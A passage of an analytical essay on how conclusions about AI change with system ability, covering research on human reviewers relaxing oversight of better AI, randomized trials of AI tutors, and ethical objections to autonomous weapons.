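The greatest harm occurs in the middle row. "A better system means fewer errors for our customers" is true if we compare the first row with the last, but false if we compare the first with the middle. This is a reversing conclusion, one that changes direction somewhere between low and full ability. An argument that assumes human-level AI usually compares the two ends, so it can be right about both and still lead to a bad decision at a firm whose system falls between them.

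Conclusions of this kind arise when people respond to a better system by, for example, checking less, using it for more cases, or getting rid of the staff who could take over if it failed. The number of errors that get through is the number of cases multiplied by the error rate and by the share of errors that the reviewer misses. In the table, the error rate falls tenfold, from 20% to 2%, while the share missed rises twelvefold, from 5% to 60%. If the reviewer had still caught more than half of the errors, the improvement would have reduced the harm. Even if the reviewer still missed only 5% of errors, a firm could lose the benefit by handling more than ten times as many cases.

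Two models of how a reviewer decides what to check disagree about machines of intermediate precision. In one, from Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a recruiter gets a signal from a machine about each candidate. The recruiter can act on the signal or investigate, at a cost C, and find out for certain whether the candidate is good. Investigating is worthwhile only if the probability that the candidate is good lies between C and 1 − C. The recruiter is always right with a useless machine, because they always investigate, and with a perfect machine, because the signal is always correct. With a machine in between, the signal is sometimes strong enough that the recruiter skips the investigation, and some of those decisions are wrong. The recruiter's accuracy is therefore a U-shaped function of the machine's precision.

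The left end of the U depends on the assumption that investigating always reveals the truth. Dell'Acqua says a more realistic version would be J-shaped. The recruiter in the model is never worse off with a more precise machine, because the saved effort makes up for any lost accuracy. But the people harmed by the mistakes, such as a good candidate whom the recruiter rejects, don't benefit from the saved effort.

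In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error grows with the time spent. Checking is worthwhile only when the system's error rate is above κ/(c − R), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there, R is the time to repair it, and c is the time lost later if nobody finds it. If κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, the threshold is 0.85%. A reviewer who knows the true error rate spends about 16 minutes on each draft from a system that errs 20% of the time, and about 4 minutes if it errs 2% of the time. In both cases, errors remain in 0.85% of drafts. A better system therefore saves reviewing time, but it doesn't reduce the remaining errors until its own error rate falls below the threshold.

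In Lijo's model, harm rises if the reviewer judged the old system accurately but overrates the new one. A reviewer who believes that a system with a 2% error rate errs only 0.2% of the time will stop checking, and the full 2% will get through. Harm also rises slightly if the reviewer's beliefs are accurate but the reviewer stops at the first error found. In that case, 0.60% of drafts go out with an error when the system errs 30% of the time, and 0.84% when it errs 2% of the time. Lijo tested part of the model, but on an AI reviewer. When told that the drafting system erred a tenth as often as it really did, the AI reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

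### Do human reviewers relax?

Researchers were studying the problem long before language models. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces it back to Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation". When machines take over routine work, people become supervisors and lose the practice they need to step in. Later studies found that reliable automation can make people complacent, so they monitor it less.

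Radiologists can readily follow bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. But every radiologist faced the same error rate, so the experiment can't show whether a more accurate system would have led to more mistakes overall.

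Dell'Acqua's experiment tests that more directly. In it, 181 professional recruiters each judged the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants, and real test scores supplied the right answers. Dell'Acqua randomly gave recruiters an AI that was always right, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI, and told them how accurate it was. Recruiters with the perfect AI did best. Those with the 75% AI did better than those with the 85% AI, and spent more time on each application.

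This matches the dip in the illustration, but the evidence is limited. The difference between the two imperfect systems was statistically significant on a ten-point scale that accounted for recruiters' confidence, but not when decisions were simply marked right or wrong. Recruiters with no AI did worst, whereas in Dell'Acqua's model people with a useless machine make no mistakes. So accuracy rose, dipped and rose again as the AI improved, and the evidence for the dip comes from comparing two systems.

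*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (+0.64 standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (+0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54).

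In one of the experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and an AI did so 73% of the time, but together they reached 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI also scored 73%, people scored 55%, and the combination scored 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule the machine. Adding a human reviewer can therefore go from helping to hurting around the point where the AI overtakes the reviewer. The experiments predate today's models, which are better than people at many more tasks, so their overall average is weak evidence about present systems.

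Studies with newer systems confirm that people miss errors. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%). In 79% of the cases where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

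That 39% is close to the illustration's 40% only by coincidence. Relaxation was only part of the reason for the 39%. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, so some participants may have lacked the skill to find them. Better evidence of relaxation is that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. One success may be enough to make people less careful, though 11 tasks from six participants are very few. The study also did not compare a weaker agent with a stronger one.

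Some people make the opposite mistake and rely on a good system too little. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) tested 127 participants on a detection task, with and without a diagnostic aid. They underused the aid, and used it less efficiently when it was more useful. Reviewers who overrule a good system too often need to trust it more, but that would be the wrong advice for the programmers. There is strong evidence that people miss AI errors, but the evidence that better AI leads to more harm overall is much weaker and depends largely on Dell'Acqua's experiment.

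### Keeping improvement steady

Employers can partly control how carefully reviewers check a system's output. But if one output in a thousand is wrong, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time, so a bonus for accuracy gives little reason to look carefully. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who find that the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as errors become rarer. Review is cheaper when a system's weaknesses are predictable, because reviewers know where to look.

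What reviewers see also affects how accurately they judge. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts with the help of an AI assistant. Showing them only the evidence it had found raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on items where the AI's own verdict was right, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong. Other displays helped more when the AI was right but lowered accuracy when it was wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), however, a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

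If reviewers stay equally careful as a system improves, results improve steadily too, and conclusions that assume human-level AI are roughly right for systems that come close to it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the use of AI to find mistakes in an American food-assistance programme. In one version, AI flags suspicious cases for people to correct, and ordinary review covers the rest. The target for errors was met by 25 jurisdictions with a relatively low rate of AI detection and by 27 with perfect detection of the errors that AI could in principle find, so a planner who assumed perfect detection would have been only slightly too optimistic.

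The simulation gives this result partly because it assumes that reviewers correct a fixed 80% of flagged errors. Flagged cases get no second review, so the plan depends more on how people handle the flags than on whether the AI raises them. If reviewers became less careful with flagged cases as the AI improved, the gain of two jurisdictions could easily disappear.

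## A test for what a conclusion depends on

The food-assistance simulation varied how well the AI found errors while keeping fixed how often reviewers corrected them. Anyone can test an argument the same way, by changing what it assumes the system can do, keeping its other assumptions fixed, and checking whether the conclusion still follows.

1. Write out the argument premise by premise, including any premise its author left unstated.
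2. Mark each ability premise and name the task and standard it requires. "The system understands contracts" is too vague to check. "The system flags every legal term that has no equivalent in the other language" is specific enough.
3. Hold the other premises fixed and vary that ability from its present level to full ability, meaning the level that the human-level assumption supposes.
4. Note where the conclusion appears, vanishes or changes direction.
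5. Attach a date and a named system to every claim about the present. "AI translators miss ambiguous clauses" might be true of one product and false of its successor a year later.

There are two ways to hold the other premises fixed. We can suppose that they are true, which shows what the machine must do for the argument to succeed, or set them at whatever the evidence supports, which shows what a better machine would achieve in the world as it is. An argument can succeed under the first method and fail under the second, so both are worth trying.

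### Four kinds of conclusion

The examples in this table concern an AI system that marks school essays.

| Kind of conclusion | When it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ability-independent | Whatever the system can do | Schools should tell pupils that an AI is marking their essays. |
| Assumption-dependent | Only if the system meets the human-level assumption in full | Schools no longer need anyone who can mark an essay. |
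| Limitation-dependent | Only while systems lack some ability | Pupils should type their essays, because the AI misreads handwriting. |
| Reversing | In one direction at low ability and the other at high ability | Letting teachers overrule the AI makes the marks more accurate. |

The last example reverses once the system marks better than the teachers do. Some conclusions change direction twice, as when reviewers relax too soon.

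Many conclusions start to hold below full ability. For example, the archive of old letters is worth searching well before the transcription is perfect. An argument that assumed perfect transcription needed less, and its author can restate it with a lower standard. Some conclusions fail even at full ability because of a premise that has nothing to do with the machine.

### The argument for AI tutors

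A popular argument in education is that schools should give every pupil an AI tutor, because human tutors greatly improve learning and AI can tutor as well as a human can.

The claim about human tutors comes largely from the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom, who reported in 1984 that an average student with a personal tutor did better than 98% of students taught in a classroom. That is a gain of two standard deviations (a standard deviation, written as the Greek letter sigma, measures how widely scores spread). Bloom called it the "2-sigma problem" because nobody could afford to tutor everyone. The website Live in the Future estimates that tutoring all 50 million pupils in American schools would cost about $300 billion a year, or $6,000 each.

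Later estimates are much smaller. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports an average gain of roughly 0.3 SD in randomised evaluations of tutoring programmes. That would move an average pupil ahead of about 62% of the others instead of 98%. It is still among the largest effects of anything schools do, so "greatly" is defensible. But a school that expected Bloom's gain from an AI as good as a human tutor would expect nearly seven times too much. No advance in AI would change that, because the premise is about human tutoring.

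Written out in full, the argument needs more premises than it states:

1. Human tutors greatly improve learning.
2. An AI tutor can find a pupil's mistake, explain it and choose the next problem as well as a human tutor can.
3. Pupils who have an AI tutor will ask it for help and think about its replies.
4. Teachers will make room for it without dropping something that teaches pupils more.
5. Schools can afford it, and they should buy affordable things that greatly improve learning.
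6. Therefore, schools should give every pupil an AI tutor.

The premises about pupils and teachers are easy to overlook because they hardly need stating when the tutor is human. For example, a pupil can't easily ignore an adult sitting at the same table and waiting for an answer. As written, only the premise about finding and explaining mistakes is an ability premise.

There is good evidence that students in some settings learn as much from AI tutors as from human ones. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutoring before a test of questions from the GRE, an American admissions exam for graduate school. Both kinds of tutor knew which questions the student had got wrong on a first test, and neither had seen the second. The students gained equally from AI and human tutoring. Oreopoulos and Low describe a similar result from five British secondary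 schools, where pupils did at least as well when an AI drafted the tutor's messages. But in that trial an expert checked each draft before sending it, and the chat opened automatically whenever a pupil's answer revealed a misconception.

Experiments like these start with a tutoring session already under way. They test whether the AI can teach, and their design guarantees the premise that pupils use it.

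### Three trials in schools and a university

Trials in ordinary classes test the other premises too. If a tutor affects only the students who use it, the average gain from offering it is

G = u × q,

where u is the share of students who use it and q is the average gain among those users. A better model can raise q directly. Whether it also raises u is a separate question.

Three randomised trials published in 2026 measured G. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google & Fab AI, 2026) covers the first, in Sierra Leone, which Ghahramani announced for Google DeepMind in June (*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, 2026). Oreopoulos and Low published the second, from Tennessee, in August. Liu, Sweet and colleagues published the third, from the University of Maryland, in October (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*).

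| Trial | System | When students used it | Students | Effect of the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google & Fab AI | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then 3.0 Pro | October to December 2025 | 1,763 in junior secondary schools | +0.26 SD in mathematics |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Khanmigo | School years 2024–25 and 2025–26 | Struggling pupils in 18 middle schools | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year in mathematics |
| Liu and colleagues | Assistant built on GPT-4o | Autumn 2025 | 2,379 undergraduates | −0.37 SD in final grades |

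The researchers randomly chose half of the mathematics classrooms in each grade at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in those classrooms used Gemini's Guided Learning feature, which mostly asks leading questions, in half of their mathematics lessons. They introduced the topic, had pupils work in pairs with Gemini, and then led a class discussion. The other classrooms carried on as usual.

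The gain of 0.26 SD has a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be slight or very large. In this trial, 69% of pupils completed the 12 hours requested, which surprised the researchers because voluntary use of new tools is usually around 5%. Google & Fab AI estimate that completing the hours raised a pupil's score by 0.38 SD, which fits the overall gain, since 0.69 × 0.38 is about 0.26. That estimate is too high if pupils who did fewer hours also benefited.

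Google was testing its own product, although an outside firm set and scored the exams. A bigger problem is that the trial compared Gemini plus a carefully structured lesson with ordinary teaching, so it can't separate any effect of Gemini from that of the lesson. The report says the intervention "is not a technological fix" and calls the teachers' part essential.

The Sierra Leone results also bear on the word "every" in the conclusion. The effect was 0.195 SD larger for each standard deviation higher a pupil started. If that relationship is linear, pupils who started about 1.3 SD below average gained nothing. According to the report, helping them "will not come for free from improving AI capabilities" such as accuracy or explanation.

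The Tennessee trial studied such pupils. Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose one or two grades in each school to use Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, during daily remedial sessions. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, gives pupils guiding questions instead of answers. Pupils in the other grades had their usual remedial lessons, often with other practice software.

Pupils with Khan Academy practised for about 30 minutes a week and learned slightly more, but the AI tutor may have contributed little to the gain. They gained about 0.007 SD per hour of practice. An earlier study of the same website without the tutor found gains of 0.005 SD per hour on average and 0.009 in the classrooms that used their practice time best.

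According to records from the second year, 96% of pupils wrote to Khanmigo at least once. But the median pupil contacted it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, which is when a tutor should be most useful. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the rest were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, clicks on suggested prompts, or replies such as "idk", and some pupils asked for jokes.

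In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, emphasises a larger figure from the trial, a gain of 0.14 SD for a full year of active participation. That figure corrects for pupils who had left the remedial programme but not for those who attended and ignored the tutor, so it is an estimate for the whole programme and provides little evidence about Khanmigo.

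At Maryland, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned half of 30 instructors to add an AI study assistant to their course websites. Within sections of the same course, students with access got final grades 0.37 SD lower than students without it. Their recorded participation, which includes quizzes, discussions and submitted assignments, was 0.90 SD lower. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower, but the evidence for this was weaker (p < 0.10).

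The assistant is unlikely to have caused a loss this large. *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) points out that only about 15% of the students who had access ever used it, and about 40% of those used it only once. If the assistant affected only its users, and the same share used it in the matched courses, q would be −0.37/0.15, or about −2.5 SD, a bigger loss than the gain Bloom claimed for a personal tutor.

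So either the offer also affected students who never used the assistant, or something else lowered the grades. For example, students might have taken an official AI tool as permission to lean on ChatGPT. With only 15 instructors in each group, chance differences in how strictly they marked could also matter. In *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026), the university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, said "we don't have clear findings from the study". The university has put off a wider launch.

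The trial also provides little evidence about tutoring. The assistant had a mode that guides students towards an answer, but by the end of term only two instructors had it switched on. Nearly three quarters of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own work.

### What a better model would change

Suppose that pupils consult an AI tutor as readily as they would answer an adult at their table, and that teachers make time for it. As the AI's teaching improves, the average gain rises towards the 0.3 SD of human tutoring. Only at the top of that range does every pupil get what a human tutor gives, as promised, so under these suppositions the conclusion is assumption-dependent. The more modest conclusion that the tutor is worth its price would hold at a much smaller gain, because the Tennessee programme cost about $15 per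 pupil a year, whereas intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars.

In Tennessee, the median pupil contacted Khanmigo in 17% of sessions with a mistake, which gives a rough measure of u. At that level of use, an AI tutor exactly as good as a human would produce an average gain of 0.17 × 0.3, or about 0.05 SD. For the average gain to reach 0.3 SD, the AI would have to be about six times as effective as a human tutor, with an effect of nearly 1.8 SD on its users. This calculation is crude, because pupils may ask for help when it does them the most good. But it suggests that with so little use, the conclusion would not hold even if the AI were as good as a human tutor.

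Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is "ready to go" for a keen pupil, but that most pupils don't use it that way. As in Tennessee, pupils in another AI tutoring programme used it little, according to LA School Report. They were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions a week but averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another.

Teachers can change some of this without waiting for a better model. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), researchers encouraged instructors to design AI tools for their own classes, and students' results in supervised exams improved. The trial covered 7,200 students over three semesters. Students' activity on their course websites did not change, so the improvement must have come from something the activity records don't capture.

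Making pupils use a tutor may not be enough. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) varied whether pupils had an AI tutor and whether they had to use it after a mistake. The AI's help made the next attempt more likely to be right, but its estimated effect on a test a week later was small and imprecise. The experiment covered only one class, so it could easily have missed a worthwhile gain.

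Three trials are too few to show why Sierra Leone had the best result. Part of the reason may be that its teachers built Gemini into their lessons. It may also be that qualified teachers are scarce there, since practice software has tended to help most where it replaces weak teaching. The trials also differed in the pupils' ages, the tests and the AI models.

None of the three used one of the leading models of December 2026, so a supporter of AI tutors could call the results out of date. That objection is fair when applied to the quality of the explanations, but weaker when applied to pupils who never asked for one, unless newer models also make pupils more willing to ask.

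### Limits of the test

Because the procedure varies one ability at a time, it can mislead when abilities work only in combination. Suppose a tutor has to spot a misconception and also explain it. If the tutor can do neither, improving just one ability doesn't help the pupil, and someone who tried each in turn would wrongly conclude that neither matters. A partial remedy is to also start with a tutor who has both abilities and remove each in turn. Removing either would make the lesson fail, which would show that both matter.

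A harder problem is that real models don't improve one ability at a time. A model that gets better at explaining algebra usually gets better at doing pupils' homework too. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems, then did worse in an exam without it. A version that only gave guidance avoided the harm. Someone who imagines that only the explanations improve may be describing a product that nobody will ever sell.

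People also disagree about which premises are ability premises. The list above treats pupils' willingness to ask for help as a fact about pupils, but getting a bored 13-year-old to try again is arguably a large part of a human tutor's skill. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports on Goblins, an AI tutor that speaks to pupils through a cartoon of their own teacher. Half of the 6,000 Arizona pupils who had it solved at least two problems a week. Jing Liu, who led the Maryland trial and also studied Goblins, suspects that the talking cartoon drew pupils in. But only 6% of the pupils used it for half an hour a week, and the study had no random assignment.

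The argument fails for Khanmigo whether or not motivating pupils counts as an ability, but the choice affects what a school might do next. If it counts, Khanmigo does not tutor as well as a human. "AI tutors do little for struggling pupils" is then a limitation-dependent conclusion, and a more engaging product could overturn it. If motivating pupils doesn't count, Khanmigo might meet the ability premise, but the premise about use is false, and the school should look at how it uses Khanmigo in lessons.

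Experiments that change the tutor but not the lessons can help settle this. In January 2026, midway through the second year of the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy set Khanmigo to open by default beside each exercise, so pupils no longer had to click on it. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it. Khan Academy has since redesigned the tutor to step in throughout practice, but schools received that version after the trial ended.

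## Autonomous weapons and objections that do not depend on technical limits

An objection to an AI system is contingent if better performance would remove it, and in-principle if it would remain even if the system performed perfectly. A school that rejects an AI tutor because pupils ignore it has a contingent objection, and should reconsider if a new version gets them asking questions. A parent who thinks that children ought to learn from people has an in-principle objection, so a better tutor gives that parent no such reason to reconsider.

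An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. In *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) separated objections based on the limits of technology, such as a weapon's inability to tell a fighter from a farmer, from ethical objections that apply whatever the technology can do. Its main examples of the second kind were the loss of human agency and responsibility in decisions to kill, the loss of dignity for the people targeted, and a growing distance from the battlefield that makes violence easier. The ICRC thought these might be the more interesting objections for policy because technological progress is hard to predict.

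The worry about distance is partly about consequences. If governments were more willing to go to war because their weapons never hit the wrong target, more soldiers would die. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins (2020) discuss a narrower category, deontological objections, which count against a weapon even if it achieves a just cause with the fewest possible casualties on all sides.

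### The case for autonomous weapons

The roboticist Ronald Arkin is the best-known defender of the idea that robots could follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) summarise his position as being that using robots is justified so long as fewer lives would be lost than if people did the fighting. Supporters expect robots to be more precise and reliable than weapons that people control directly, and to lack emotions such as the fear that may lead a soldier at a checkpoint to shoot the driver of a car that brakes late.

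The argument needs some unstated premises:

1. Using a weapon is justified if it would cost fewer lives than using soldiers.
2. A robot can tell combatants from civilians, recognise people who are wounded or surrendering, and judge how much force is proportionate, at least as well as soldiers can.
3. Commanders would use robots in the same situations, and as often, as they would use soldiers.
4. Robots would take the place of soldiers who might otherwise die.
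5. Therefore, using robots is justified.

The second premise, the ability premise, follows from assuming human-level AI. A robot that only matched soldiers would still save lives, because the enemy would be shooting at machines. But as the ICRC points out, remote-controlled weapons also protect soldiers, so protecting them is a reason for autonomy only where people would react too slowly, such as when a missile is approaching a ship.

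Improving the robot cannot guarantee the premise about how often commanders would use it. If robots killed half as many civilians per operation but governments mounted three times as many operations, civilian deaths would rise by half. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, replies that gunpowder, steamships and nuclear weapons also gave some countries a temporary advantage, so anyone who rejects robots on this ground should reject almost all new military technology. These examples show that the danger is not unique to robots, but it could still be large.

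### The responsibility gap

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asked whom we should try when the pilot is a machine. Skerker and colleagues set out the argument in steps, which run roughly as follows:

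1. We may wage war only if we can justly hold someone morally responsible for the enemy deaths we cause.
2. We cannot justly hold the programmer or the commanding officer responsible for deaths that an autonomous weapon causes.
3. We cannot justly hold the weapon responsible.
4. There is no other plausible candidate.
5. So there is nobody whom we can justly hold responsible for these deaths.
6. Therefore, we may not wage war with autonomous weapons.

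Sparrow excuses the programmer because the machine learns from experience and so behaves in ways its designers can't predict. He compares the officer to a commander whose subordinate disobeys an order. The machine is not a suitable target for punishment unless it can suffer. By the time it could suffer, it would probably be a full moral agent, and sending it to die in place of a soldier would be no moral improvement.

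Sparrow's objection about responsibility applies only to machines with an intermediate degree of autonomy. On his view, the maker or user of a machine with little autonomy is responsible for what it does, and a fully autonomous machine is responsible for its own actions. No one is responsible for what a machine in between does, because it is independent enough to excuse its makers but not enough to be blamed itself. Simpson and Müller suggest that a machine whose programmers have fixed its aims falls below this middle range. If so, the objection doesn't apply to a present-day weapon that attacks whatever matches a stored description of a tank.

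The objection is also weaker than it first appears if the weapon performs perfectly. Two of the 2020 article's three co-authors had argued earlier that if a weapon never makes mistakes, it is puzzling why it should matter that nobody would answer for a mistake. Sparrow's first premise, as worded above, also covers lawful killings, so a defender could insist that someone must answer for those. But the example that makes the premise persuasive, the bombing of surrendering soldiers, is a crime and not a lawful killing.

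Simpson and Müller reject the premise about programmers and officers. They compare nearly autonomous robots with the child soldiers of the Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group. The children partly understood what they were doing, but this did not excuse the group's leader, Joseph Kony, who armed them and sent them to kill. People who entrust a lethal task to someone not quite competent to do it are responsible for what happens.

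Simpson and Müller also deny that every wrongful death must be somebody's fault. Suppose engineers build a bridge to a sensible standard and a once-in-300-years flood destroys it. People may die without anyone being to blame, because making the bridge strong enough would have used resources that could do more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability a tolerance level. For a military robot, they say, public authorities would have to set that level, engineers build to it, and commanders stay within the approved conditions of use.

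### Who bears the risk

People who cross a bridge benefit from it and accept a small risk, but civilians in an enemy country haven't agreed to face robots, which most obviously benefit the soldiers who stay at home. To decide whether imposing this risk is unfair, Simpson and Müller compare policies for a population of 20 million in which everyone starts with a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 people would be expected to die.

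| Policy | Risk after the policy | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as before. Policy G is also unequal, but it makes everybody safer. Let r₁ be the risk of unjust death that civilians face from an all-human army, and r₂ their risk from an army that includes robots. If r₂ < r₁, using robots resembles policy G, since civilians gain something and the soldiers who stay at home gain more. Simpson and Müller conclude that robots are permissible if r₂ is below r₁ and as low as technology allows, and that nobody may deploy them if r₂ is above r₁.

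Their own reasoning requires a stricter test than a lower average risk. Suppose robots halve the overall risk to civilians but often mistake long farm tools for rifles. Farmers may be in the same position as the unlucky million under policy F, and an average value of r₂ would not show it. A fair comparison would have to estimate the risk separately for groups the machine is likely to misidentify.

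### Respect for the enemy

Simpson and Müller's argument protects civilians, and it takes for granted that combatants have no complaint about being killed. Sparrow's later objection, from 2016, concerns the combatants:

1. A just attack requires an interpersonal relationship with its target, in which the attacker acknowledges what makes that person a legitimate target.
2. A robot can't have such a relationship, because it can't appreciate or judge reasons for acting.
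3. The robot's decision comes between the target and the person who launched it, so that person doesn't have the relationship either.
4. Therefore, an attack by an autonomous weapon profoundly disrespects its target.

Sparrow takes the requirement from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's essay *War and Massacre*. The requirement resembles the ICRC's point about dignity, that it matters how people die as well as whether they die.

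Sparrow acknowledges that the third premise is the most doubtful. A robot that isn't a moral agent seems no more able to break the relationship between the person who launched it and the target than a long-range missile is. If the robot is a moral agent, it can itself acknowledge the target. Skerker and colleagues add that methods of war widely thought evil in themselves, such as poison gas and napalm, cause gratuitous suffering, but autonomous weapons need not.

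The missile comparison is weaker when the person launching the weapon doesn't know whom it will attack. The ICRC contrasts an order to hit one armoured vehicle at a street corner now with an instruction to hit any vehicle of a certain type in an area over the next few hours. In the second case, the user chooses a description and the machine's sensors find whatever fits it. Landmines work somewhat like this, because the soldier who lays one does not know who will step on it. If delegation is disrespectful in itself, then a mine that kills only soldiers is also disrespectful, and the objection is much older than AI.

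### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) asked readers to imagine a sociopath who joins an army fighting a just war. The man obeys every rule about sparing civilians and limiting force, but other people's suffering gives him no reason to hold back. They argued that if his presence on the battlefield is troubling even though he breaks no rules, the presence of an autonomous weapon is troubling too.

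1. Anyone who makes life-and-death decisions in war must act for the right moral reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires mental states such as beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness.
3. Autonomous weapons have no such states.
4. Therefore, they can't act for the right reasons, and armies should not let them make these decisions.

This argument applies even to a weapon that passes every test of accuracy, but it still depends on the machine lacking a mind like ours. A machine with a conscious mind might satisfy the requirement, so "independent of technological capability" is slightly too strong a description of these objections.

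Skerker and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2015 article, later pointed out that a machine that can't act for the right reasons also can't act for the wrong ones. If most soldiers killed out of hatred, a concern about motives might be a reason to replace them with machines. Dombrovszki replies that just war theory traditionally requires right intention from the leaders who take a country to war, and that the chain of command places responsibility on officers. On this view, it may be enough for the officer who gives an order to have good reasons for it.

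### The comparison with driverless cars

Dombrovszki argues more broadly that nearly all the objections to autonomous weapons would also count against driverless cars. Hackers could take over either machine. A car may have to choose whom to hit, and it has no moral reasons for its choice. If it kills a pedestrian, lawyers and philosophers have the same difficulty deciding whom to blame. Ethicists writing about cars usually try to solve that problem so that the cars can go on the road, but those writing about war often treat it as grounds for a ban.

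The charge succeeds on responsibility. If engineers and insurers can manage a responsibility gap for self-driving cars, it is hard to see why an army, with its formal chain of command, could not. The comparison is less convincing on accuracy. Dombrovszki argues that navigating a city is at least as hard for a machine as telling soldiers from civilians, since drivers break rules and pedestrians appear where they shouldn't. But some fighters disguise themselves in civilian clothes, and pedestrians seldom try to fool a car.

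Purves, Jenkins and Strawser had anticipated the comparison with driverless cars. They answered that people build cars for peaceful purposes, and that a car would rarely make a lethal decision while a weapon would do so routinely. Dombrovszki replies that combatants are legitimate targets, so a comparison of how often the machines kill should count only accidental killings of civilians. This reply misses the objection to autonomous weapons, which is about how an army may kill legitimate targets.

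A charge of inconsistency also doesn't settle which view should change. Dombrovszki accepts that people could be consistent by rejecting all these machines, and Purves, Jenkins and Strawser thought it plausible that no autonomous system was fit to make serious moral decisions.

### What soldiers owe each other

Skerker and colleagues looked for an objection that applies to war in particular:

1. Combatants may kill one another because each side has given up its right not to be attacked, in return for the same permission to attack.
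2. They have given up that right only to agents who can weigh moral reasons and understand the value of human life.
3. Machines can't understand that value, because they have no personal projects and no sense of their own mortality.
4. A soldier can't transfer a permission to something incapable of bearing the duties that go with it.
5. Therefore, whoever deploys an autonomous weapon against combatants breaks the agreement and disrespects them.

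The comparison with cars doesn't answer this version of the objection, because drivers and pedestrians have no agreement that lets them kill one another. Simpson and Müller's calculation doesn't answer it either, because lowering the risk to civilians doesn't help a soldier who never agreed to be a machine's target.

The argument's weak point is its claim about what soldiers have agreed to. Skerker and colleagues model an agreement among volunteers and leave aside conscripts, whose case is more complicated. They also rely on the doctrine that soldiers on both sides have equal rights to kill, which many recent philosophers of war reject. A self-interested soldier might even prefer to face a machine if it was more likely than a frightened opponent to spare someone trying to surrender. The premise about transferring permission raises the same difficulty as Sparrow's objection from respect, since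 a soldier who launches a weapon may be using a tool rather than transferring permission to it.

Skerker and colleagues aim only to explain why people find these weapons grotesque. They take no position on whether the disrespect would outweigh the lives the weapons might save.

### Rejecting a weapon without rejecting it in principle

None of the four objections clearly succeeds, though the one about soldiers' duties holds up best against the replies. It doesn't follow that armies may use the weapons they have now. Simpson and Müller defend killer robots in principle but would forbid any robot that raises the risk to civilians. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack three civilians for every 100 combatants and a robot wrongly attacks five. Someone who rejects every in-principle objection should still oppose that robot.

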